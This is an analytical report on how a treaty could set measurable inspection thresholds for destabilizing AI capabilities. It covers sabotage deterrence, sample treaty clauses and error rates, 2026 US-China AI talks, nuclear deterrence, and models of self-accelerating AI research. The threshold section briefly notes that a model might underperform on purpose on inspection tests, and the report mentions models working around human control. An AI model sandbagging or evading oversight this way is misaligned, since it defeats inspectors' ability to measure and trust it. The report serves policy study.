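# Measuring strategically destabilizing AI capabilities for an inspection treaty

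## What is an inspection threshold for AI, and why do states discuss one?

An inspection threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is the measured level at which a treaty would require a state to declare an AI project, admit inspectors to it or stop it. No treaty contains one yet. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors already check declared stocks of nuclear material. The worry behind it is that a system that could do AI research by itself, break into defended networks, plan a war or sway a whole population might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position.

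Strategists disagree about whether any of these abilities would go that far. An AI ability is destabilizing if it would give a rival government strong reason to act before the other side can use it, and a well-founded suspicion may be reason enough. Most AI projects do not raise such suspicion, or should not. But the data centres (halls of specialized computer chips) that could produce a dangerous system also run chatbots and office software, and the two uses look the same in satellite images. An inspection threshold is an attempt to distinguish these uses by measurement.

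### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument for such a threshold comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival getting close to it: the rival may gain overwhelming power if it keeps control of the system, and the system may harm everyone if the rival loses control. Because waiting looks dangerous in either case, they expect the state to prefer sabotaging the project early.

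A state would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves to covert cyberattacks, which could spoil a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. It then rises to open attacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centres. If every great power can do this and knows that the others can, none should expect a dash for superintelligence to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the great powers' situation, with or without a treaty.

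A threat of sabotage restrains a rival only if the rival knows what would provoke it. If state A would sabotage any large data centre that state B builds, B gains nothing by holding back and may as well race. B has a reason for restraint if A tolerates ordinary commercial work and attacks only a bid for dominance, but A must be able to tell the difference, and B must believe that A can. Otherwise, A might attack a commercial AI company by mistake or recognize a bid for dominance too late to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to spell out the ladder of escalation and to let each other see more of what happens inside data centres.

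Their scheme does not depend on a treaty, but a treaty with inspections would add to it by replacing some of the guesswork with evidence. The scheme's critics and defenders disagree partly over where anyone could place the red line.

### What inspectors would do

No inspectorate for advanced AI exists, so any account of how one would work is speculative. States would presumably begin by declaring their large data centres and the projects that use them. Inspectors would visit, compare the declarations with the chips and electricity consumption they found, read the logs of training runs and question staff. They would then test the models. Each step involves secrets that a laboratory would be very reluctant to show to a rival's officials. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest having AI systems do some of the inspection. These systems could examine code and commands on site and report only whether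 the project keeps to its declared limits.

Testers usually assess and compare AI models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Older benchmarks mostly consist of questions with known answers. To test the abilities that worry strategists, testers more often give whole jobs to AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out many steps in a row towards a goal.

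An agent's score depends on the tester as well as on the model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, for instance by giving it better instructions, better tools or more attempts at each task. Poor elicitation produces a score that is too low. A developer that tests its own model for advertising has a strong incentive to elicit well, but a state that wants to stay under a treaty limit would benefit from a low score, so inspectors would have to guard against deliberately poor elicitation.

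Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Even if a model correctly solves ninety of a hundred programming puzzles, it does not follow that the model could replace a research team, because the puzzles may be shorter and tidier than research.

Much of the public evidence about the strongest models comes from system cards, the reports in which developers publish their safety and capability tests. Inspectors would find these cards useful but would be unwise to rely on them, because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. Developers also usually publish a card when they release a model, so there may be no card for the system a rival fears most if its owner never releases it.

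### The four parts of a threshold

A threshold that inspectors can apply has four parts: the thing measured, the cut-off, the accepted error and the time left to respond. Inspectors could not apply "stop at superintelligence", because two of them could look at the same system and disagree about whether it had reached that point. A number alone is not much better. The clauses below come from an imaginary treaty, and their figures are only illustrative. The first clause specifies what is measured.

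> *The inspectorate shall measure the share of the 200 sealed tasks in Annex A that a system completes without human help. Each task takes an experienced AI engineer about one week.*

This clause specifies an ability (engineering work on AI) and a way to observe it. Its drafters could have chosen to measure something else, such as the computing power a project uses. Parties could still dispute the wording, for example over whether a system has had human help if an engineer restarts a crashed program. The tasks are sealed because a model trained on them might pass by recalling the answers. The next clause sets the cut-off.

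> *A Party shall declare, and open to inspection, every project whose system can complete 60 percent or more of the Annex A tasks.*

There is no natural boundary at 60 percent, so negotiators would have to argue, under pressure from both sides, that systems below it are tolerable and systems some way above it are not. A 10 percent cut-off might cover every serious AI company and overwhelm the inspectors. With a 95 percent cut-off, the event the treaty was meant to prevent might happen before any system reached that level. A treaty could also use several cut-offs, requiring a declaration at the lowest and a halt at the highest.

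> *The test procedure shall detect at least 95 of every 100 systems whose true rate is 60 percent or more. It shall wrongly flag no more than 5 of every 100 whose true rate is below 45 percent.*

The true rate is the share of tasks the system would complete from an endless supply of similar ones. Inspectors have only 200 tasks, so the score depends partly on chance. If each task is an independent trial, the standard error of a score near 60 percent is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. A system with a true rate of exactly 60 percent would therefore score under 60 nearly half the time. To catch 95 of every 100 such systems, inspectors would have to flag any system that scores about 54 percent or higher. They would then flag very few systems with true rates below 45 percent, but the clause doesn't guarantee that a system with a true rate between 45 and 60 percent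 will be either flagged or cleared.

That calculation accounts only for chance. Weak elicitation, or a model that underperforms on purpose, can shift a score by much more, and adding tasks does not fix either problem. Failing to detect that a project has crossed the threshold leaves the other side exposed, while a false alarm could lead to sabotage of a project that had followed the rules. If a treaty does not address error, each government must decide for itself how much doubt to tolerate, probably during a crisis.

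> *Each Party shall admit testers every 60 days and shall report any result above the line within 7 days. The project shall then halt for 90 days.*

This last clause is meant to leave the other side time to respond. Whether it does depends on how long a state needs to get from the cut-off to an advantage it can use, which the treaty does not set. Suppose that takes 180 days. In the worst case, a system crosses the cut-off just after a test, the next test comes 60 days later, and the report follows a week after that. The rival learns of the system on day 67 and has 113 days left, even if the project ignores the order to halt. If faster progress shortens the 180 days to 60, the report arrives a week too late, and a more accurate test would not help. The drafters would have to require more frequent tests or lower the cut-off, and a lower cut-off would cover more harmless projects. Because a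 change to one of the four parts affects the others, the drafters have to settle them together.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed only on ways to talk to each other about AI. During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. A first exchange followed in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced two firmer results from Xi's state visit to Washington later that month: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for the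 two sides to contact each other about AI incidents.

The two governments described the deal in nearly the same words but named its subject differently. In the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The American name therefore does not mark a level of ability or single out the kind of system that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about.

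Some observers have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements still did not settle who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Gilad Abiri points out in an opinion piece, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that such a channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, which is much closer to what an inspection threshold would cover.

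Both sides had hinted at what the November round might cover. People involved in the negotiations told the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September and that specific questions would wait for the next session. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* puts definitions first among these questions, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It argues that later coordination is impossible without shared definitions. It also lists open questions about incident reports, including the deadline for making one and the consequences of failing to report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*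 (2026). Sharing test methods would bring the two countries closer to a common measurement, but they would still be far from agreeing on what score should trigger an inspection.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The main result on AI, as Bessent described it the next day, was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers how armed forces use AI, not what an AI system may be able to do, so a state could keep to it while building the system its rival fears. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"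 for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, but this is weak evidence.

The United States and China have not agreed on a capability threshold. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session planned for November. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe the leaders' own talks, and five days later Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month.

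Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) did not expect substantial cooperation soon. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

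## When would an AI capability give one state a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in a post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis. Later writers on AI and geopolitics apply the idea to states, often under other names. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

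Definitions of a decisive advantage vary in how much they require. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a demanding one, under which a state must be able to get its way "across all levers of power" and hold that position indefinitely. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that a state could be nearly certain of winning and still suffer great harm, perhaps losing some of its own cities, and reserves "overwhelming" for an advantage that the state could also use with almost no harm to itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves a rival's nuclear deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overcomes that deterrent. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense, though a rival might find either one intolerable.

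The argument that AI could give one state a decisive advantage requires four premises to hold at once: some capability yields overwhelming force, it arrives faster than rivals can respond, the lead lasts long enough to use, and the leader can neutralize nuclear retaliation. If each premise had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 24 percent. The premises are not independent, however, because very rapid progress would make each more likely.

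### Overwhelming force

The usual case for the first premise is that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone else, so its rivals would always be preparing for its previous weapon. This argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) mentions missile defences, new drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, but puts more weight on the pace of development.

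*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who liken a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Readers had already argued over that example in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, under KatjaGrace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One commenter noted that a few hundred Spaniards with better technology had twice conquered an empire. Others replied that the Spanish also had disease, hostages and many local allies on their side. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too.

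Mateusz takes the opposite lesson from Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still did not get the government it wanted. These wars are better evidence about ruling a country than about defeating its army. American forces took Baghdad within weeks in 2003, and the failure came afterwards. A government that fears for its survival would find little reassurance in expecting its conqueror to struggle to govern.

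### Speed, and the slowness of armies

The size of an advantage depends on how quickly rivals can match it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid leap, because with gradual improvement other states would run their own projects and keep rough parity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made much the same point in the 2014 reading group. He thought very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

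*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), links the temptation to attack to how quickly the benefits of AI arrive. If they arrive gradually, the weaker side loses more by striking than by waiting, but if they arrive abruptly, a preventive strike may look like the smaller loss.

Steady progress in AI can have abrupt effects, for example in military planning. A planner's horizon is the number of successive decisions ahead that it can evaluate reliably. Some moves are traps, which look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. If the damage appears at the eighth decision, a side whose horizon grows from five to seven still can't detect the trap. With a horizon of eight, it can avoid the trap and also set it for an opponent whose horizon is still seven. This is theory, and nobody has shown that real campaigns contain many such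 traps, but it explains how a small lead in planning could matter a great deal.

Armed forces, though, are slow to absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mostly on how well militaries assimilate it, and that an unprepared military could have plenty of AI available and be unable to use it. Dumbacher (2025) adds in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AI, like other information technology, has military effect only once someone integrates it with hardware or infrastructure. Doctrine, testing and bureaucracy would lag even if AI progressed very quickly, according to the interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

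This objection is strong for anything that needs factories, crews and years of exercises. It is much weaker for a cyberweapon, which a small unit could use soon after it works. The strength of the objection depends on how long conversion takes compared with the length of the lead. A state that is six months ahead in AI but needs five years to field a new weapon gives its rival time to catch up.

### A lead of a few months

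Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a wide gap would open. They put China only about six months behind the United States as of 2025 and describe progress up to then as digestible. They also argue that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, by copying the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). In July 2026, the American defence think tank NIPP (2026) still judged China to be behind in general-purpose models and in the hardware to run them.

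Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months is little guide to what would happen after one side fully automated AI research, because that side might leap ahead to superintelligence before the other could follow. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending the original deterrence paper explained that the threat to a rival comes from the gap in capability, and that faster progress turns the same gap in time into a larger gap in capability.

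At the present pace, a six-month lead equals six months of progress. If both sides' research speeds up tenfold, but the follower's speed-up comes six months after the leader's, the lead grows to five years of progress at the old pace and stays there for as long as both keep up the new speed. So the present closeness of the two countries does not refute Hendrycks and Khoja, but their reply depends on a forecast that automated research would bring a very large speed-up.

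Theft could shrink the gap again but might not close it. Delaney notes that China has fewer AI chips and might stay behind even with the same models. Patell and Guest observe that a rival might expect any American advantage to be temporary, and would then have less reason to start a war over it.

The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the obvious precedent for a temporary lead. The United States did not use it to conquer the world, and opinions differ on whether it could have. One participant in the reading group thought a quick attack on Soviet cities might have succeeded. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few bombs would not have defeated it.

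### Nuclear retaliation

A state that led in everything else would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that these weapons are a key check on even very advanced states that want to impose their will on weaker ones. Patell and Guest describe the attacker's problem in terms of expected harm, the damage from retaliation multiplied by its probability. The attacker has to reduce this below a disastrous level, and since one warhead can destroy a city centre, the acceptable level is close to zero.

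Destroying a rival's entire nuclear arsenal in a first strike is hard. If the rival had 400 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 20. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 400, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97 percent against each one, assuming the outcomes were independent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore said in an interview with Rodriguez that even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would not change the stakes. No leader could rehearse the actual strike, either. Delaney adds that a state can protect its nuclear command systems from disabling cyberattacks by disconnecting them from outside networks.

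Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed argument on the other side. An attacker would have to meet six requirements:

- stop the rival from launching on warning;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its silos;
- intercept whatever survives;
- overcome the political taboo on using nuclear weapons.

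Pimpale holds that cost, more than physics, has kept an attacker from stopping its rival's retaliatory missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the rival can add missiles for far less than the attacker must spend to stop them. If AI-assisted engineering cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the attacker. Interceptors also reduce the number of warheads the first strike must destroy. In the imaginary case above, a defence that stopped 95 percent of the 20 surviving warheads would let through one on average.

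That example assumes a hundredfold cut. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The accounts cited in support are from two American rocket companies, which spent 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on production and operations. If AI made all the research and office work free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also need much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper, because research and testing account for most of their price. But building and launching tens of thousands of interceptors would still take time and be hard to hide, and the rival could meanwhile add silos, sabotage the leader's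 AI projects or press for a treaty.

The last premise is the weakest of the four. However, a capability can be destabilizing without being decisive, because rivals act on what they expect to happen. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. According to Pimpale, governments would build more warheads and allow themselves less time to decide whether to launch even if they only suspected that their deterrent was weakening.

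### A submarine and ten times faster science

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, because an enemy cannot easily find them. Pruet and colleagues use them to show how faster science could affect military plans. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, each of which should serve for decades. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030 on, then by 2040 the science would be where planners would have expected it to be in 2130.

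The paper concludes that before the twelfth submarine is first deployed, sensing science would be fifty years beyond the level its designers expected by the time it retires. The formula also gives the date when sensing science reaches that expected level. If the submarine is due to retire around 2080, that date is 2035, before its first patrol. With only a twofold speed-up, the date is 2055, when the submarine still has about 25 years to serve.

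Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast, although researchers are working on the components. AI already helps pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, and better superconductors would make the sensors more sensitive. Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed AI breakthrough in superconductors. Pimpale describes another route, which uses radar satellites to look for wakes, lasers to reach 200 metres below the surface, and underwater drones to track a submarine after other systems have found it.

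Even with the science needed to detect submarines, an attacker would still have to build the sensors, spread them across an ocean and keep each submarine's position current until a weapon arrives. The same science might also help the defender build quieter submarines. But the defender is committed to each hull for forty years, while the attacker can add sensors every year. A tenfold speed-up in research would favour whichever side can replace its equipment sooner, which here is probably the attacker.

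### Five criteria

The four premises and the objections to them suggest five criteria for a destabilizing capability. The first is the size of its effect on the balance of power. The second is speed, or how quickly the effect could appear. The third is exclusivity, or how long one state could keep the capability to itself. The fourth is ease of conversion, or how little else a state would need to turn the capability into power. The fifth is the lack of a counter, and the most important counter to consider is nuclear retaliation. The table applies these criteria to the four abilities that worry strategists most. Its entries are judgements, and evidence could change any of them.

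| Criterion | AI research | Cyber operations | Military planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Potentially the largest, since it could improve the other three abilities | Large, but probably below the nuclear level | Large if one side plans well beyond the other's horizon | Very uncertain; might change a government without a war |
| Speed | Months to years | Hours or days once a tool works | Possibly sudden, as planning depth passes a trap | Probably months or years |
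| Exclusivity | High if progress outruns theft and imitation | Often brief, because defenders repair the flaws they discover | Moderate; depends on computing power and secret data | Low; many actors have similar models |
| Ease of conversion | Low; the state must still build weapons or other systems | High for a state with access to the target | Moderate; commanders must trust the advice | Moderate; the state must reach its audience |
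| Lack of a counter | Rivals can sabotage or steal, but perhaps only early on | Partial counters: repairs, isolated networks, retaliation | Rivals can use AI planners and keep their nuclear weapons | Partial counters: censorship, rival messages, public distrust |

AI research ranks first despite its low score for conversion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a national project would, by default, automate AI development first and then the other technologies that could give a decisive advantage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar point about small groups inside a state. Once AI can improve itself, it could soon surpass human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Rivals could eventually patch their systems against a single cyberweapon, but a state that monopolized very fast AI research could keep producing new weapons.

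NIPP objects to this approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and that it is a mistake to count and cap it like a class of weapons, because states really compete over computing power, chip factories and talent. The low conversion score for AI research reflects part of that objection. But a general-purpose technology can include activities that a rival has good reason to fear, and fully automated research is the clearest candidate.

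Persuasion is the hardest capability to classify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "super-persuasion" among possible non-violent routes to a decisive advantage, but only as a question for research. Such a route could avoid nuclear retaliation because there might be no attack to retaliate against.

### Why biological weapons are a different problem

Biological weapons could kill more people than any of the four abilities in the table would directly. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless discuss AI help with such weapons mainly under terrorism and nonproliferation. They worry that widely available AI virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

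Under these criteria, AI help with biological weapons would not give a great power a decisive advantage. A great power has its own biologists and laboratories, so the help adds less to its abilities than to those of a small group. A contagious pathogen could spread back to the country that released it, and it would leave the victim's missiles intact, so the attacker would gain little and invite retaliation. A state might try to protect itself from the pathogen by secretly vaccinating its own population, but a campaign of that size would be hard to hide and would not remove the threat from the missiles. The danger grows with the number of people who have the capability, so it calls for safeguards on every widely available model, whereas a treaty about dominance is mainly concerned with the few most advanced projects.

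### What companies and the European Union track

AI companies and the European Union keep lists of dangerous capabilities and risks, but they wrote them with misuse and loss of control in mind, so the lists only partly overlap with the strategists' worries. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 sets thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for autonomous AI research and development, and keeps cyber operations under investigation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and development, and instrumental reasoning (a model's ability to work around human control). The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 names four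 systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

In these versions, all three companies treat automated AI research as a separate category, but the EU Code does not. Only Google DeepMind and the Code include manipulation, the nearest equivalent to mass persuasion. None of the four lists includes military planning.

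## How could automated AI research turn a small lead into a large one?

AI research differs from most other research because its product can do more of the research. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model as research agents, which write code, run experiments and look for better ways to build models. They find a method that halves the computing power needed to run a model of a given quality. The company uses it in the next model and can run two thousand copies of the old quality, or fewer copies of a better model, on the same chips. It has gained research labour without hiring anyone, and it can use that labour to find the next improvement.

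If each round of automated research takes less time than the one before, the leader completes more rounds in each successive six-month period. A rival that starts six months later therefore falls further behind, even if it makes no mistakes.

Companies already run this loop with people in it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) mentions an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made. In AI-assisted research like this, people still choose the questions and judge the answers, so the amount of useful labour depends on how much AI work they can direct. In fully autonomous research, AI systems do all of this, and the amount of labour depends on the number of chips and how efficiently models use them. This fully autonomous cycle is called recursive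 self-improvement, and it is one candidate for a treaty's red line.

The change from one to the other would probably be gradual. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical marker: the point at which a company would rather do research with only its AIs than with the best human team in the world and no AI.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the calculation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match it by a factor of about 700.

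Because effective compute is a product, the (logarithmic) growth rates of its two factors add. Set the normal growth rate of effective compute to 1, and let training compute supply a share *s* of it. Algorithmic efficiency supplies the other 1 − *s*. Now suppose total growth doubles to 2 while training compute grows no faster than before. Efficiency must then supply 2 − *s*, so its growth rate has risen by a factor of

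(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

This factor is 2.5 if compute's share of normal growth, *s*, is a third, and 3 if it is half. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to tenfold. Those rates imply that *s* is between about 0.38 and 0.59, and that the factor is between 2.6 and 3.5.

Labour has to increase by a larger factor than the rate of algorithmic progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power for experiments, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times the labour (2.5²), and making them improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour.

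In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, applies this reasoning to Anthropic. Cotra starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before. Allowing for doubt about how much of the doubling came from AI, Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress sped up by a factor of two to three, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the labour estimate to about ten times, because months of faster progress use up the easy discoveries sooner and the next ones take more work.

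This tenfold figure is an uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a company with an uplift of ten would be equally willing to keep its AI or trade it for having every employee do ten hours of work, including meetings, in each hour on the clock. That speed-up is worth much more than ten times as many employees, who would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, however many people it added.

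The result depends heavily on the assumption that research output grows with the square root of labour, which is an exponent of 0.5. The table shows how much labour it would take to double overall progress under other exponents, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Exponent on labour | Compute supplies a third of growth | Compute supplies half of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
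| 0.5 | 6 times | 9 times |
| 0.33 | 16 times | 27 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.7 for research in general, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending. AI companies spend much more on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and by the same reasoning the exponent for AI would be about 0.33. Cotra's square root, which is an exponent of 0.5, lies between the two.

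The allowance for ideas getting harder to find is even rougher. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow fourfold a year, and research becomes twice as hard whenever efficiency doubles. After three months of tripled algorithmic growth, efficiency is twice what it would otherwise have been, so keeping up the pace takes twice the research output. Because output grows with the square root of labour, that takes four times the labour, which raises the required uplift from 9 to 36. If algorithmic growth only doubles, the required uplift rises from 4 to 8 over the same period. Cotra's estimate of ten is near the bottom of that range, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate but only weak support for it.

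### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Even with a large uplift today, the loop will keep accelerating only if AI adds research labour faster than the labour needed for each new discovery grows. Let *r* be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when a company doubles its cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research labour. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of research adds more than enough labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next, and slows if *r* is below 1.

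The table shows this effect in months. In every row, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and the rate of discovery is proportional to the labour available.

| *r* | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 24 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 44 months | 104 months |

Against a rival six months behind, the leader starts with algorithms that are twice as efficient. If *r* is 2, then when the leader completes its tenth doubling, the rival has completed just over three, and the leader's algorithms are about 108 times as efficient as the rival's. If *r* is 0.8, they are only about 15 percent more efficient by the leader's tenth doubling. The growth in the top row cannot continue forever, since the formula gives infinite efficiency before the end of the 21st month and real algorithms have limits, but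 the lead becomes very large well before that.

Estimates of *r* are close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gave a range of 1 to 4 in 2025. They concluded that AI software probably improves fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months on the same chips. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which covers every row of the table.

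Tadepalli also argues that a single number is not enough. In the simplest growth models, enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an outstanding one, which is hard to believe of AI research. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without increasing the AI workforce. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the factor that prevents it.

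When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people still did most of the work. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing how fast models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

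Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that a self-sustaining loop would require each extra point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At 15 percent a point, that would nearly double research productivity, which is roughly what the next doubling of efficiency requires. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was 9 percent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about half, which is too little to sustain the loop.

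These two results are compatible. Tadepalli projects where recent trends would lead if they continued, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate where the loop stood at the time. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the gain per point had been rising, and they published their calculation before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out.

### Would something else hold research back?

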